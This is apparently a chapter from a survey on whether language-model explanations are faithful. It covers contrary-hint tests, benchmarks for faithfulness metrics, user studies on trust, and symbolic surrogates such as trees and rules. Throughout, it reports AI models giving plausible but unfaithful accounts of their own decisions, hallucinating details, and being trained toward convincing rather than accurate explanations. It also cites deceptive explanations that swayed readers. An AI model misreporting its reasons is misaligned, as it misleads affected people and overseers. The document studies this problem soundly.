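An explanation may rest on something that isn't in the input, such as a fact about the world, and then there is nothing in the question to edit. *FaithLM* (2024) gets around this by adding a sentence to the question. In its example, a language model answers "no" when asked whether the positive poles of two magnets can pull each other closer, and the explanation is that similar poles push each other away. A second language model writes the opposite, that similar poles pull each other closer, and the researchers put this in front of the question. The model now answers "yes". The contrary-hint score is

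S = f(X) − f(X | ¬E)

where f(X) is the strength of the model's original answer to question X, E is the explanation, and ¬E is its opposite. A large drop is supposed to mean that the explanation contained something the answer depended on.

The researchers also use the score to improve explanations. They give the explainer its earlier attempts and their scores, and it writes a new explanation. This repeats for up to 20 rounds or until the contrary statement flips the answer. With GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 as explainers and two small models as targets, the scores rose on all three datasets and ended above those of explanations written in a single attempt.

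This method has a weakness, because the added sentence may change the model's answer regardless of what produced the first one. For example, the lender's language model refused a loan because of a manager's note but then wrote about late payments and debt. If someone adds "late payments and high debt are no reason to refuse a loan" to the application, the model may well grant the loan, and its false explanation would get a high score. Repeated optimisation could make this worse, because it favours any text whose opposite pushes the model towards another answer. The sentence "this applicant should not get a loan" would score very well, although it explains nothing.

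The score also depends on whether the contrary statement really contradicts the explanation. *FaithLM* checked this with automatic classifiers, and two of them rated up to 86% of the statements as contradictions on one dataset and up to 82% on another. The method also requires a model that accepts text as input, so it can't be used on the lender's formula.

Many explanations do not even support the answer they come with. Zhao and Daumé measure this with a version of "weight of evidence", a statistical measure of how strongly evidence supports or undermines a claim. By their measure, more than 62% of the language models' explanations were not consistent with the prediction. But passing such a test is little evidence of fidelity. The lender's sentence would presumably pass whatever the real reason for the refusal, since late payments and debt are good reasons to refuse a loan.

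### Testing the tests

To check whether a test detects unfaithful explanations, researchers need examples they already know to be faithful or unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, create them by changing the facts a model relies on. They edit one copy of a model to treat Berlin as the capital of France and another to treat London as the capital. Both copies answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital, but for different reasons. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is therefore faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second. In the main experiments, the researchers make the edit by adding a statement to the prompt, and they write the explanations in advance.

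A test's diagnosticity is the share of such pairs in which it gives the faithful explanation a strictly higher score than the unfaithful one. Picking at random would give 0.5. Zaman and Srivastava tried seven tests on two models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Four of the tests come from Lanham and colleagues, who altered a model's chain-of-thought to see whether the answer changed. Another, CC-SHAP, computes how much each input word contributed to the answer and to the explanation, and checks whether the two match. These are some of the results from the first version of the paper:

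| Test | Fact checking, Qwen | Fact checking, Gemma | Counting, Qwen | Counting, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the reasoning with dots | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.432 | 0.266 |
| Cutting the reasoning short | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.468 | 0.286 |
| Adding a mistake | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.579 | 0.417 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.609 | 0.581 |
| CC-SHAP on chain-of-thought | 0.559 | 0.598 | 0.539 | 0.506 |
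| Simulatability | 0.013 | 0.077 | 0.011 | 0.011 |

The dots test was the best test on one model's fact checking but well below chance on the other model's. Paraphrasing was the most consistent, but it was never far above chance on these tasks. On a third task, which required several steps of reasoning, no test was significantly better than chance. The paper's first version concluded that all the tests often fail to beat a random choice. A revised version is less negative and rates the dots test best overall.

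Some of the low scores reflect the benchmark's design. Simulatability gets a score near zero because the benchmark counts ties as failures, and ties are almost guaranteed. In this version, the reader predicts only the answer to the original question, and the explanations "Berlin is the capital" and "London is the capital" both lead to "no". Counterfactual simulatability uses other questions, and one about whether Berlin is the capital would distinguish the two explanations. The near-zero score is therefore not evidence against the method of Mayne and colleagues.

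Ties also explain why it matters how finely a test measures. When Zaman and Srivastava recorded only whether the answer changed, not how far its probability moved, the dots test's score fell from 0.824 to 0.008 for Qwen on fact checking. *CASE* (2026), which proposes a way to make chain-of-thought more faithful, still uses the coarse measure, reporting the share of 500 answers that change. Such an average can show that one model relies on its reasoning more than another, but not whether a particular explanation is faithful.

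A weakness of the benchmark is that it assumes each edit worked. The researchers checked this by comparing the probabilities that the edited model assigned to the two explanations. In a fourth task, on analogies between capitals and countries, the supposedly faithful explanation was the more probable one in less than half of the pairs, so the labels for that task and the scores that depend on them are doubtful. The result can also depend on the choice of test, since Zaman and Srivastava found in their work on hints that a text can fail one test and pass another.

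A more general problem with altering inputs is that the answer may change just because the new input, such as a row of dots or half a sentence, is of a kind the model has rarely seen. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) warns against basing conclusions on such inputs. It instead uses activation patching, in which researchers copy internal values from one run of a model into another and observe how the output changes. They then compare what drives the answer with what drives the explanation. This method avoids odd inputs but requires access to the model's internals, so it doesn't work with query access alone.

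Testing an explanation on changed inputs can be unfair even when the changes are realistic, because an explanation of one decision doesn't have to cover every other decision. The lender told one applicant that late payments and high debt were the reason for the refusal, without claiming that there were no other grounds. Two of the rule's four errors, on the applicants with three late payments and low debt, arise only because the reader took the explanation to cover every refusal. A more cautious reader would apply the rule only to the six applicants who have at least one late payment and high debt. The rule is right about four of them and wrong about the two who have collateral and only one or two late payments.

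## What fluent explanations do to the people who read them

Mayne and colleagues used language models in place of human readers. A human reader, such as a loan applicant, can respond to an explanation in ways that have little to do with each other. Applicants may like the sentence about late payments and high debt because it is clear and sounds reasonable. They may trust it and accept the refusal without asking for a review. Or they may use it to predict what the lender's model would decide, for instance if they pledged a car. Applicants would probably like and trust the sentence, but it leads to a wrong prediction because it leaves out collateral.

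Sun similarly distinguishes plausibility from utility, which is whether an explanation helps people achieve their goals, such as making more accurate decisions. Utility is harder to measure because doing so requires tasks with known answers.

### What readers thought of SHAPstories

In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 turn the SHAP values for a prediction into a short story. In one of their surveys, 66 members of the public each read two stories. They found the story a convincing interpretation of the prediction in 93% of cases, and 92% said they would like to use such stories. But they saw only the input features and the story, not the SHAP values, so they couldn't check whether the story matched the model.

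Thirty-six data scientists, who did see the SHAP values, found the stories convincing in 78% of cases. Only 39% said the stories made them more confident in their own understanding, but 92% expected the stories to do this for the general public. Five objected that the stories contained assumptions that went beyond the facts.

One of the printed stories contains an error that is easy to miss. GPT-4 wrote that a rejected loan applicant lived in "their own house", although the table of features lists the housing as rented. The story still fits Martens and colleagues' description of the stories as understandable, natural and sufficiently detailed.

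Another of their surveys shows that an explanation can be convincing even if it contains little information about the model. They showed 82 people pictures that an image classifier had mislabelled. Each person wrote an explanation of the mistake and compared it with one by GPT-4. For some pictures, GPT-4 was given the part of the image that changed the label when blurred. Readers found these explanations at least as convincing as their own in 75% of cases. For the other pictures, GPT-4 did not have this information, and the figure was still 67%. In one example, the classifier labelled a lighthouse as a missile, and blurring a cloud changed the label. Without that information, GPT-4 gave an equally reasonable-sounding explanation, that the lighthouse had an elongated shape.

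The project's last survey tested comprehension. Sixty-eight people played bank employees and answered questions about a credit model, sometimes with a story and sometimes with a chart of the SHAP values.

| Task | Correct with story | Correct with chart |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the best one-sentence summary of the reason | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| Say how a change in two features would affect the decision | 64.7% | 48.5% |
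| Pick the statement that matches the story or chart | 67.6% | 61.7% |

The second task is the closest to predicting the model's behaviour, and the stories helped there, though about a third of readers still got it wrong. The large gap on the first task mostly shows that people can summarise a text more easily than a technical chart. The results are also less certain than they look, because every question concerned a different applicant, so the stories and charts explained different decisions, some of which may have been easier to understand. The study also had no group without an explanation.

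When the same people decided on loans themselves, they matched the model's decision 44% of the time, whether they saw a story or a chart. Most of them (72%) rated the stories better for speed, but they took about 11% longer to answer with a story than with a chart.

### When the explanation is wrong

To find out whether readers notice errors, researchers need explanations they know are wrong. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 online workers each judge whether 20 claims were true, with one of five kinds of help. Half of the 20 claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be misleading, using facts from Wikipedia. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 at the time) gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims. The table shows the workers' accuracy, split by whether ChatGPT's verdict was right.

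| What the worker saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

Overall, ChatGPT's explanations raised the workers' accuracy from 59% to 74%. Workers were about as accurate with the passages (73%) but took two and a half minutes per claim instead of one. A worker who always agreed with ChatGPT would have scored 78%, so the workers' own judgement seems to have added nothing on average. When ChatGPT was wrong, workers did worse with its explanation than with no help.

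The workers who caught a wrong explanation most often did so by noticing that it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT rejected a claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then wrote that he died in Massachusetts and was buried in the Bronx. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, which would make their wrong explanations harder to catch.

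Explanations that argued both sides reduced the errors readers made by trusting ChatGPT, but also made readers doubt it when it was right. According to the table, these explanations raise readers' accuracy by 21 points when ChatGPT is wrong and lower it by 14 points when it is right, so they improve overall accuracy only if ChatGPT is wrong more than 40% of the time.

This experiment tested whether readers could judge a claim about the world. Claims about a model, which it didn't test, are probably harder to judge because readers can't look them up. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites a study by Sharma and colleagues that comes closer to testing this. When its participants saw the answers separately, they rated those with unfaithful explanations as just as trustworthy as those with genuine ones.

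### Length and confidence

A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and these probabilities are a fairly good guide to whether its answer is right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) tested how much of this information reaches the reader. In its experiments, 301 people read a model's answer and explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was correct. The score was the share of pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, in which the correct answer had the higher estimate. Guessing would score 0.5. The models' own probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, but the readers' estimates scored only about 0.59 to 0.60.

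Steyvers and colleagues then varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. Readers were more confident in answers with long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) than in those with short ones (24 to 34 words). They were least confident when they saw only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." The extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 on this with long explanations and 0.57 with the single sentence.

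Readers did respond sensibly to expressions of doubt. Their estimates were much closer to the truth in cases where the wording happened to match the model's probability. But the answers they chose were no more accurate. Most readers lacked specialist knowledge, so knowing that the model was unsure didn't help them find a better answer. A loan officer with experience and access to the file might make more use of the same warning.

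### Following advice about loans

In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 people judged ten loan applications each. They made a decision, saw the advice of a model that was right 70% of the time, and could then change their decision. One group saw only the advice. A second also had a dashboard with several types of explanation, including SHAP values and the smallest change to the application that would reverse the advice. A third got the same explanations from a scripted chatbot, and a fourth from a chatbot that also referred to the participant's own reasons. A fifth could ask GPT-4 anything, and GPT-4 used the same explanation tools to answer.

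| Group | Agreed with the advice | Changed a wrong decision after right advice | Kept a right decision despite wrong advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 74% | 35% | 57% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 86% | 50% | 29% | 65% |
| Scripted chatbot | 89% | 60% | 23% | 67% |
| Chatbot using the participant's reasons | 85% | 52% | 26% | 64% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 89% | 48% | 11% | 63% |

All four kinds of explanation made people follow the advice more, including when it was wrong. The differences in accuracy weren't statistically significant, and no group did better than the model alone. People who talked to GPT-4 spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 22 minutes for those who saw only the advice. The GPT-4 group kept only 11% of their correct decisions when the model disagreed. That figure is based on few cases per person, since the model is wrong only about three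 times in ten. It is significantly lower than the dashboard group's 29%, but He and colleagues report no significant difference between the three chatbots.

According to their abstract, the chatbots gave people a better understanding of the model, but the study's own test found no significant improvement over the dashboard. They also compared the three features each participant named as most important to their decision with the model's SHAP ranking. The GPT-4 group's choices matched the ranking least well among the four groups that got explanations. This is an imperfect test of understanding, since participants can know what the model relies on and disagree with it. Still, the GPT-4 group agreed with the model's advice as often as any other group without adopting its reasons, which looks more like trust than understanding.

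*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker effect in an experiment with 320 people, who predicted whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and some also saw its explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The type of explanation accounted for about 3% of the variation in how often people followed the prediction and less than 1% of the variation in their accuracy, an effect that was not significant. People followed GPT-4o significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none.

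Marusich and colleagues predicted that more persuasive explanations would make people rely on GPT-4o more and decide less accurately. Neither happened, and the extreme style may have put readers off. An unplanned analysis suggests that the extra reliance didn't raise accuracy because people followed wrong predictions more often, and this increase was at least as large as the increase for right ones.

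All of these explanations were written in good faith. The paper also cites a 2025 experiment by Danry and colleagues in which deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more often than honest ones.

### Readers who can check the reasoning

Some experiments have found that explanations improve decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from a model that was right 60% of the time. They got 48.5% right when they saw only the model's predictions and 72.5% right when they also saw its explanations. With explanations, they did better than the model alone, though they avoided only 47.5% of its errors. In a smaller study, *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers judged how far one party could trust another. Explanations raised their accuracy by 29% and their confidence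 by 25%.

The LSAT result probably differs from the others because a logic question contains everything needed to answer it. Readers who would not have found the argument themselves can still check each step. Palod and colleagues deliberately made checking difficult by giving high school graduates very hard science and maths problems. Each of the five groups had 25 people, who saw four right and four wrong answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1.

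According to their abstract, reasoning texts and one-sided explanations make people accept answers regardless of whether they are correct, but the numbers are less clear. People who saw only the answers accepted 61% of the right ones and, going by the reported figures, about 54% of the wrong ones. With the full reasoning text, people accepted 76% of the right answers and about 53% of the wrong ones, a slight improvement in judgement. With a one-sided explanation, they accepted 75% of the right answers and about 57% of the wrong ones. With arguments for and against, they accepted 68% and about 47%. The groups were small, so gaps of a few points could easily be due to chance.

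Readers' preferences again differed from what helped them. They rated the full reasoning texts and their summaries least helpful for understanding how the model reached its answer, but their judgements were most accurate, at 60%, with either the full texts or the two-sided explanations.

A loan applicant is in a worse position than someone with an LSAT question. The applicant can confirm that they have two late payments, but not that these were the reason for the refusal. Confirming the late payments may make the rest of the explanation more believable.

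### Training for plausibility

*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) argues that the way language models are trained favours convincing explanations over faithful ones. A model first learns to imitate human writing, so it learns to give the kinds of reasons people give. Developers then have people rate its answers, and train it to give more of the kind the raters prefer. The raters can judge whether an explanation is coherent, but they can't see the computation it is supposed to describe.

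This matters most when a model does something strange, like the German credit model that counted having no known savings in an applicant's favour. A rater would probably prefer a false explanation that called the lack of known savings a risk, and training on that preference would teach the explainer to write more false explanations. Agarwal and colleagues describe a hypothetical doctor who accepts a prediction of epilepsy because the explanation cites blood tests, although the model relied on the number of days since the last appointment.

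They present no experiment and claim only that such training could conflict with faithfulness. Style advice usually lowered rank accuracy in He and Martens's repair loop, which gives the claim a little support. But large commercial models, which developers train heavily on human preferences, described SHAP values most accurately. That accuracy may not carry over to self-explanations, where the model has no table to copy from.

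The obvious reply is that an explanation is useless if nobody understands it, and Agarwal and colleagues accept this for some uses. A student who asks for the value of 5! needs to see 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120, even if the model remembered the answer. But the student wants an explanation of factorials, not of the model, so this example doesn't show that faithfulness is unimportant. The SHAP charts are a better example of why explanations must be understandable, because only a third of readers could pick the right summary from a chart. Even a perfectly faithful chart would have misled or confused most of them.

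But an explanation can be easy to understand without being chosen for how convincing it sounds. The lender could write, "We refused the loan because you had two late payments, high debt and no collateral. With collateral, we would have approved it." This is as simple as the original sentence, it is true of the model, and it tells the applicant what to do. The lender can write it because the formula is short. For a model made of hundreds of trees, someone would first have to find a short, true summary.

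## Giving the language model a symbolic model to describe

A program can search for a small symbolic model, such as a single tree or a few rules, that summarizes a larger model, even one made of hundreds of trees. The language model then only has to put the relevant part into plain English, and anyone who doubts the text can compare it with the tree or rules.

If the lender replaces its formula with a written rule, a text that correctly restates the rule accurately describes how the lender decides. If the lender keeps the formula and fits a rule to imitate it, the rule is a surrogate, and the text accurately describes the lender's decisions only where the rule and the formula agree.

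### Following one path through a tree

Suppose a program has fitted this decision tree to the lender's decisions:

1. If there are three late payments, refuse. Otherwise go on.
2. If there are no late payments, grant. Otherwise go on.
3. If the debt is low, grant. Otherwise go on.
4. If there is collateral, grant. Otherwise refuse.

The tree agrees with the formula for all 16 applicants. For the applicant with two late payments, high debt and no collateral, the path from top to bottom is "fewer than three late payments, at least one late payment, high debt, no collateral: refuse". An explainer could write, "We refused the loan because you have at least one late payment, high debt and no collateral." This explanation includes collateral, and the applicant can see from "at least one" that waiting for one of the two late payments to drop off won't help. The explainer still needs some judgement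 to leave out "fewer than three late payments", which is on the path but isn't a reason to refuse anyone.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, use paths like this to explain agents that act step by step. They begin by looking for the tree

π̂ = the π in Π with the lowest average L(s\*, a\*, π)

where Π is the set of allowed trees, s\* is a state the agent was in, a\* is what it did there, and L is the penalty when the tree chooses differently. Training on the agent's own runs is not enough. A tree that makes one mistake can end up in a state the agent never visited, where it has learned nothing and will probably make another. An algorithm called DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation") therefore lets the tree act as well, adds the states it reaches to the training data with the agent's choice in each, and fits the tree again.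 Zhang and colleagues describe their method as needing only observed states and actions. But a log of past behaviour wouldn't contain the agent's choices in states it never reached, so DAgger needs query access.

The researchers fit the tree once for each agent. To explain an action, a program follows the tree from its root to a leaf, uses a template to turn the tests on that path into text, and puts the text into a prompt. The rest of the prompt is fixed and contains a description of the environment, a note on how to read the path, and a few worked examples.

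The main test was a simulated rescue mission in 20 rooms, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims, some of them hidden under the rubble. Agents with the Rescue strategy clear rubble and treat victims as soon as they find them. Search agents explore every room first, and Fixed agents walk a set route and ignore everything else. If an engineer moves east and the path tests only whether rooms have been explored, the explainer can infer that the engineer is searching and ignoring any rubble it can see.

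For comparison, GPT-4 also wrote explanations from either a sample of the agent's past states and actions or the current situation alone. A domain expert graded the explanations by hand. The table shows how often they named the right strategy, and each figure for Search and Rescue is based on 20 explanations.

| Strategy and situation | Decision path | State-action samples | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
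| Rescue, goal more than one move away | 70% | 75% | 25% |
| Rescue, goal one move away | 100% | 75% | 90% |
| Rescue, action also fits Search | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Search, goal more than one move away | 90% | 40% | 20% |
| Search, goal one move away | 100% | 70% | 40% |
| Search, action also fits Rescue | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed | 80% | 5% | 0% |

When an action fitted both strategies, GPT-4 tended to assume that an agent on a rescue mission was rescuing. This was often right for Rescue agents and always wrong for Search agents, even when GPT-4 had samples of the agent's actions. Only giving GPT-4 the path overrode the assumption. Explainers that guess from a credit model's feature names have the same weakness, so this result is good evidence for giving them a symbolic model.

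Path-based explanations were not always better. Zhang and colleagues mention one exception, Rescue agents with a distant goal, and suggest that those paths are harder to read because they test for rubble and unexplored rooms at the same time. In their results, path-based explanations also did worse when a Search agent was one move from its goal, naming the specific goal 70% of the time, compared with 95% for explanations based on the samples and 90% for those that used neither. When the goal was more distant, path-based explanations named it only 25% of the time, though the alternatives did worse.

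GPT-4 was also asked to predict the agent's next action from its own explanation. With the path, its accuracy was usually 80% to 95%, but for Rescue agents one move from their goal it was only 40%, compared with 75% with the samples. The path contains only the tests behind the current action, so it gives little information about what comes next if that action completes the goal.

For Fixed agents, the samples again gave better predictions than the path (65% against 40%), but the reasons given with them were never right. GPT-4 detected that the agent went north and south, but not why. This matters when explanations are scored by the predictions they allow, because the predictions can be right even when the reasons are wrong.

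An earlier version of the work, *Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), gives rates for hallucination, meaning false information presented as fact. Depending on the strategy and situation, the rate was 0% to 15% for explanations based on the path and 12% to 60% for those based on neither the path nor samples. For Fixed agents, explanations based on samples had a higher rate (57%) than those based on neither (30%). The researchers think GPT-4 is more cautious when it has less information.

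The agents in these tests followed strategies that the researchers had written themselves, so the researchers could check the explanations against the true strategy, which is rarely possible. But a strategy written as rules about rooms and rubble is unusually easy for a tree to imitate. None of these figures measures how often the tree and the agent choose the same action. The results show that the method can work when a good tree exists, but not how often one exists for a neural network.

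### What readers could predict

In the 2025 study, 29 people watched an agent's recent moves, predicted the next one, read an explanation and predicted again. They predicted significantly better with a path-based explanation than with no explanation, an explanation based on samples, or the path itself in template form. Their accuracy did not differ significantly between path-based explanations and a human expert's. The sizes of the advantages are unclear because the main text and the appendix assign the same three odds ratios (14.2, 18.1 and 4.0) to different comparisons.

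The most interesting comparison is with the template, because both texts come from the same path. GPT-4 must have added something useful, presumably by inferring from the tests what the agent was trying to do.

Participants' preferences did not match their performance. They liked path-based explanations no better than sample-based ones, and significantly preferred the human expert's explanations to the path-based ones. Some said in interviews that a sample-based explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but could have been valid for a different agent, yet they rated it as highly as the path-based one. In the 2023 study, 40 participants preferred path-based explanations to sample-based ones and did not prefer the expert's, so neither preference seems stable.

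Participants also marked statements they thought were false, but their marks weren't significantly related to the actual hallucinations. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people can't reliably detect hallucinations. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out some ability, but it provides no evidence that a lender could rely on its customers to do the checking.

In a small test in the 2023 work, ten people could question the explainer in a chat. They found the chat helpful when the agent explored, which they had not expected it to do, and unnecessary when it carried out a rescue. They commonly asked "what if" questions, which a path alone can't answer. For example, the lending applicant's path shows that the tree tested for collateral, but not what lies on the other branch.

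### Translating the question instead

TalkToModel answers "what if" questions by running the target model. In *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022), a language model translates the user's question into a query in a small formal language. A program runs the query on the data and the target model, and the system builds its reply from the results. The query is the symbolic part, so the system doesn't need a surrogate of the whole model to answer a question about predictions.

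Someone might ask what the model predicts for patients over 30, and what it would predict if their body mass index rose by 10. The query filters the patients by age, changes the index and calls the model again. In the printed conversation, the share of patients with predicted diabetes rises from 53.2% to 69.9%. The loan applicant could ask about pledging a car in the same way, and the answer would come from the lender's own formula.

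Questions about which features matter still need a post hoc method. For these, the system generates several feature attributions, compares their fidelity to the target model and keeps the most faithful one. The reply can still be wrong if the system misinterprets the question.

Slack and colleagues tested the translation step by comparing the model's queries with correct ones for reworded questions on three datasets. Their best model, a fine-tuned T5 Large, produced exactly the right query for 77% of questions about diabetes, 66% about reoffending and 64% about credit. When the correct query had a structure not seen in training, these figures fell to 51%, 24% and 45%. The researchers also blocked any output that broke the formal language's grammar, so every query runs, but it may not be the one the user meant. Current models would probably do much better than T5, which is old. The system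 also repeats the conditions in its reply ("on data with age greater than 30"), so an attentive user can spot some mistakes.

In a user study, 73% of healthcare workers said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel than a dashboard, and about 85% of machine-learning graduate students found it easier. These ratings do not measure fidelity.

### When the symbolic model makes the decisions

A lender that wants no gap between the rules and the decisions can decide by the rules. Cheng, Kadıoğlu and Wang (2026), in *BOOLXLLM*, do this for a bank that wants to know which customers will sign up for a product. Their classifier is a logical rule R, which a search program finds by maximising

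S(R(X), y) − λC(R), with C(R) no greater than C′

where S is how well the rule's predictions on the data X match the true outcomes y, C is the rule's complexity, C′ is the most complexity the user will accept, and λ sets the price of complexity. Rules may include operators such as "at least three of these five conditions". A decision tree needs 19 tests to express that one condition, so trees are not always the most readable choice.

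GPT-5.2 helps before and after the search. It discards features that look irrelevant (4 of 20 in the test) and suggests rounder thresholds, such as a call longer than 400 seconds instead of 393. The resulting rule had a balanced accuracy of 86%, about the same as a rule found using all 20 features. GPT-5.2 then explains the rule in words.

In the printed example, the rule predicts a sale if the call lasted more than 550 seconds, the last contact was at most 100 days ago, or the month is March. One customer's call lasted only 141 seconds, but the bank had contacted them six days earlier. GPT-5.2 correctly gave recent contact as the reason. In its general explanation, it also suggested that customers may have more money in March because of tax refunds. The rule includes the month but nothing about tax or money, so a reader might wrongly think the bank had looked at customers' finances.

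The prompt instructs GPT-5.2 to "use business sense", which encourages such additions. It also has GPT-5.2 classify the customer from the rule, so the text could justify a decision that the rule doesn't make. Comparing GPT-5.2's decision with the rule's output would reveal this, but Cheng and colleagues don't report doing so. They claim that basing the text on the rule preserves fidelity and reduces hallucination, but they don't measure either one.

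*End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents INSIGHT, a system that plays Atari video games. It trains a neural network to play while a second model, made of short equations, learns to copy the network. The equations use the positions of objects on the screen to score each possible move. After training, the equations play the game themselves, so any difference between them and the neural network no longer affects the explanation.

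The equations scored about as well as a comparable neural network on all nine games. In *Pong*, they averaged 20.9 points and the network 20.4. This suggests that a readable model need not perform worse. However, the equations still need a separate neural network to find the objects. That network's position estimates were off by an average of 1.4% of the screen in *Pong* but 16% in *Freeway*, so an explanation can describe the equations perfectly and still be wrong about what is on the screen.

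Equations were harder to put into words than rules. At first, GPT-4 would say, for example, that the policy was "complex". Luo and colleagues therefore had it work in three steps, first from positions to intermediate quantities, then from those quantities to the scores for each move, and finally to a summary. For explanations of a single move, they also gave GPT-4 numbers measuring how sensitive the choice was to each position.

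According to one explanation, the *Pong* player's move depended more on the opponent's paddle than on the ball. An explainer would not guess this from the rules of the game, and it suggests that the player was exploiting an opponent with fixed habits. But the same set of explanations was wrong about the movement of the player's own paddle, and included a claim about that movement's effect on the score for "up" that the equations did not clearly support. Luo and colleagues point out these errors themselves and leave measuring the quality of the explanations to future work.

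Additive models are easier to describe because each feature has its own separate effect. *InterpretML* (2019), a software framework, includes a kind called the explainable boosting machine:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, g adapts the sum to the type of task, β₀ is a constant, and fⱼ is a curve that the program learns for feature j. The tool TalkToEBM connects a language model to models of this type.

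The lender could also use an additive model that gives 1 point for one or two late payments, 3 points for three, 1 point for high debt and 1 point for missing collateral, and refuses applicants with 3 or more points. This model makes the same 16 decisions as 2L + 3HN with a threshold of 5. An explainer could truthfully tell the applicant that clearing both late payments, paying down the debt or pledging a car would each be enough for approval.

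### Explanations in the user's own concepts

A symbolic model can only use concepts in its vocabulary. Suppose the program that fits the lender's tree has no data on collateral. Its tree can then agree with the formula for at most 14 of the 16 applicants. One tree that reaches 14 refuses applicants who have three late payments, or who have high debt and at least one late payment. For the applicant with two late payments, the path through this tree produces the same sentence as before about late payments and high debt. A reader could not tell from the tree or the text that a concept is missing.

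Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Gap*, built a system that can detect this. Users first supply concepts, such as "on a ladder" or "skull on the left" in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, and the researchers train a small classifier to recognise each one. The user then proposes an alternative to the agent's plan. If the alternative fails, the system looks for a missing precondition, a fact that must be true for an action to work:

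1. List every concept that is absent in the state where the action failed.
2. Sample nearby states in which the action works.
3. Strike out every concept that is absent in any of them.
4. Report one of the concepts that remain. If none remain, report that the vocabulary is incomplete.

In the game, moving left fails because a skull is in the way, so the system gives the missing precondition "skull not on left".

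If the alternative works but costs more, the system learns the lowest cost of an action whenever certain concepts are present:

cost(concepts, action) = lowest cost of the action in any state with those concepts

It then looks for concepts in each step of the alternative whose minimum costs add up to more than the cost of the agent's plan. For example, attacking the skull costs at least 500, while the agent's whole plan, which jumps over the skull, costs 20.

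The loan applicant could ask why the lender didn't grant the loan. The concepts "low debt" and "has collateral" are both absent in their case. Among nearby applicants, who also have two late payments, one with high debt and collateral got a loan, which rules out "low debt" as a requirement. Another with low debt and no collateral also got one, which rules out "has collateral". No concepts remain, so the system reports that it needs another. If someone adds "low debt or collateral", that concept survives, and the explanation becomes "a loan requires low debt or collateral, and you have neither".

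With too few samples, a wrong concept may survive by chance, and the classifiers can also be wrong. The system therefore estimates the fidelity of each explanation by computing a confidence that accounts for both problems, and withholds explanations whose confidence is below a threshold. The system does not include a language model, but one could easily put its findings into words.

Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021), in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, argue that AI systems need such an interface even if they don't use symbols internally. They expect most concept lists to be incomplete, and warn that abstractions a system invents for its own use may mean nothing to people. The intermediate quantities in INSIGHT's equations may be an example. The paper suggests that if a system's reasons involve concepts people don't have, the system may first have to teach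 people those concepts.

### A surrogate is not the target

Rudin's advice to use readable models instead of explaining black boxes is hard to argue against when the symbolic model is a surrogate, such as a decision tree. The tree could replace the black box if the two matched on every input. Otherwise, the tree is wrong about the black box's output for some people, and the explanations they get will be as fluent as the accurate ones.

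Zhang and colleagues accept that their explanations may not reflect the agent's actual decision process, but argue that an explanation only has to be faithful enough to be useful, just as people's rough ideas of what a pet is thinking help them plan. That is reasonable for someone who works next to a robot and soon sees whether it does what they expected, but a loan applicant usually gets one decision and no such feedback.

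Even perfect fidelity doesn't establish the reasons for a decision. The lender's tree above tests late payments first. Another tree could test collateral first, then debt, then late payments. If an applicant has collateral or low debt, this tree refuses them only if they have three late payments. Otherwise, it refuses them if they have one or more. Both trees match the formula for all 16 applicants.

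For an applicant with three late payments, high debt and no collateral, the first tree's path is "three late payments". The second tree's path is "no collateral, high debt, at least one late payment", which wrongly suggests that pledging a car would help. The score would still be 6. Another branch of the second tree contains that information, but an explainer given only the path doesn't have that branch.

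With real data, many different rules usually fit about equally well. Cheng and colleagues print one rule that uses recent contact and the month, with a balanced accuracy of 0.863, and another that uses interest rates and whether the customer is a student, with a balanced accuracy of 0.855. If the bank decides by one of these rules, that rule is the reason for the decision. But their scores would give little basis for choosing between them as explanations if both were surrogates for a black box.

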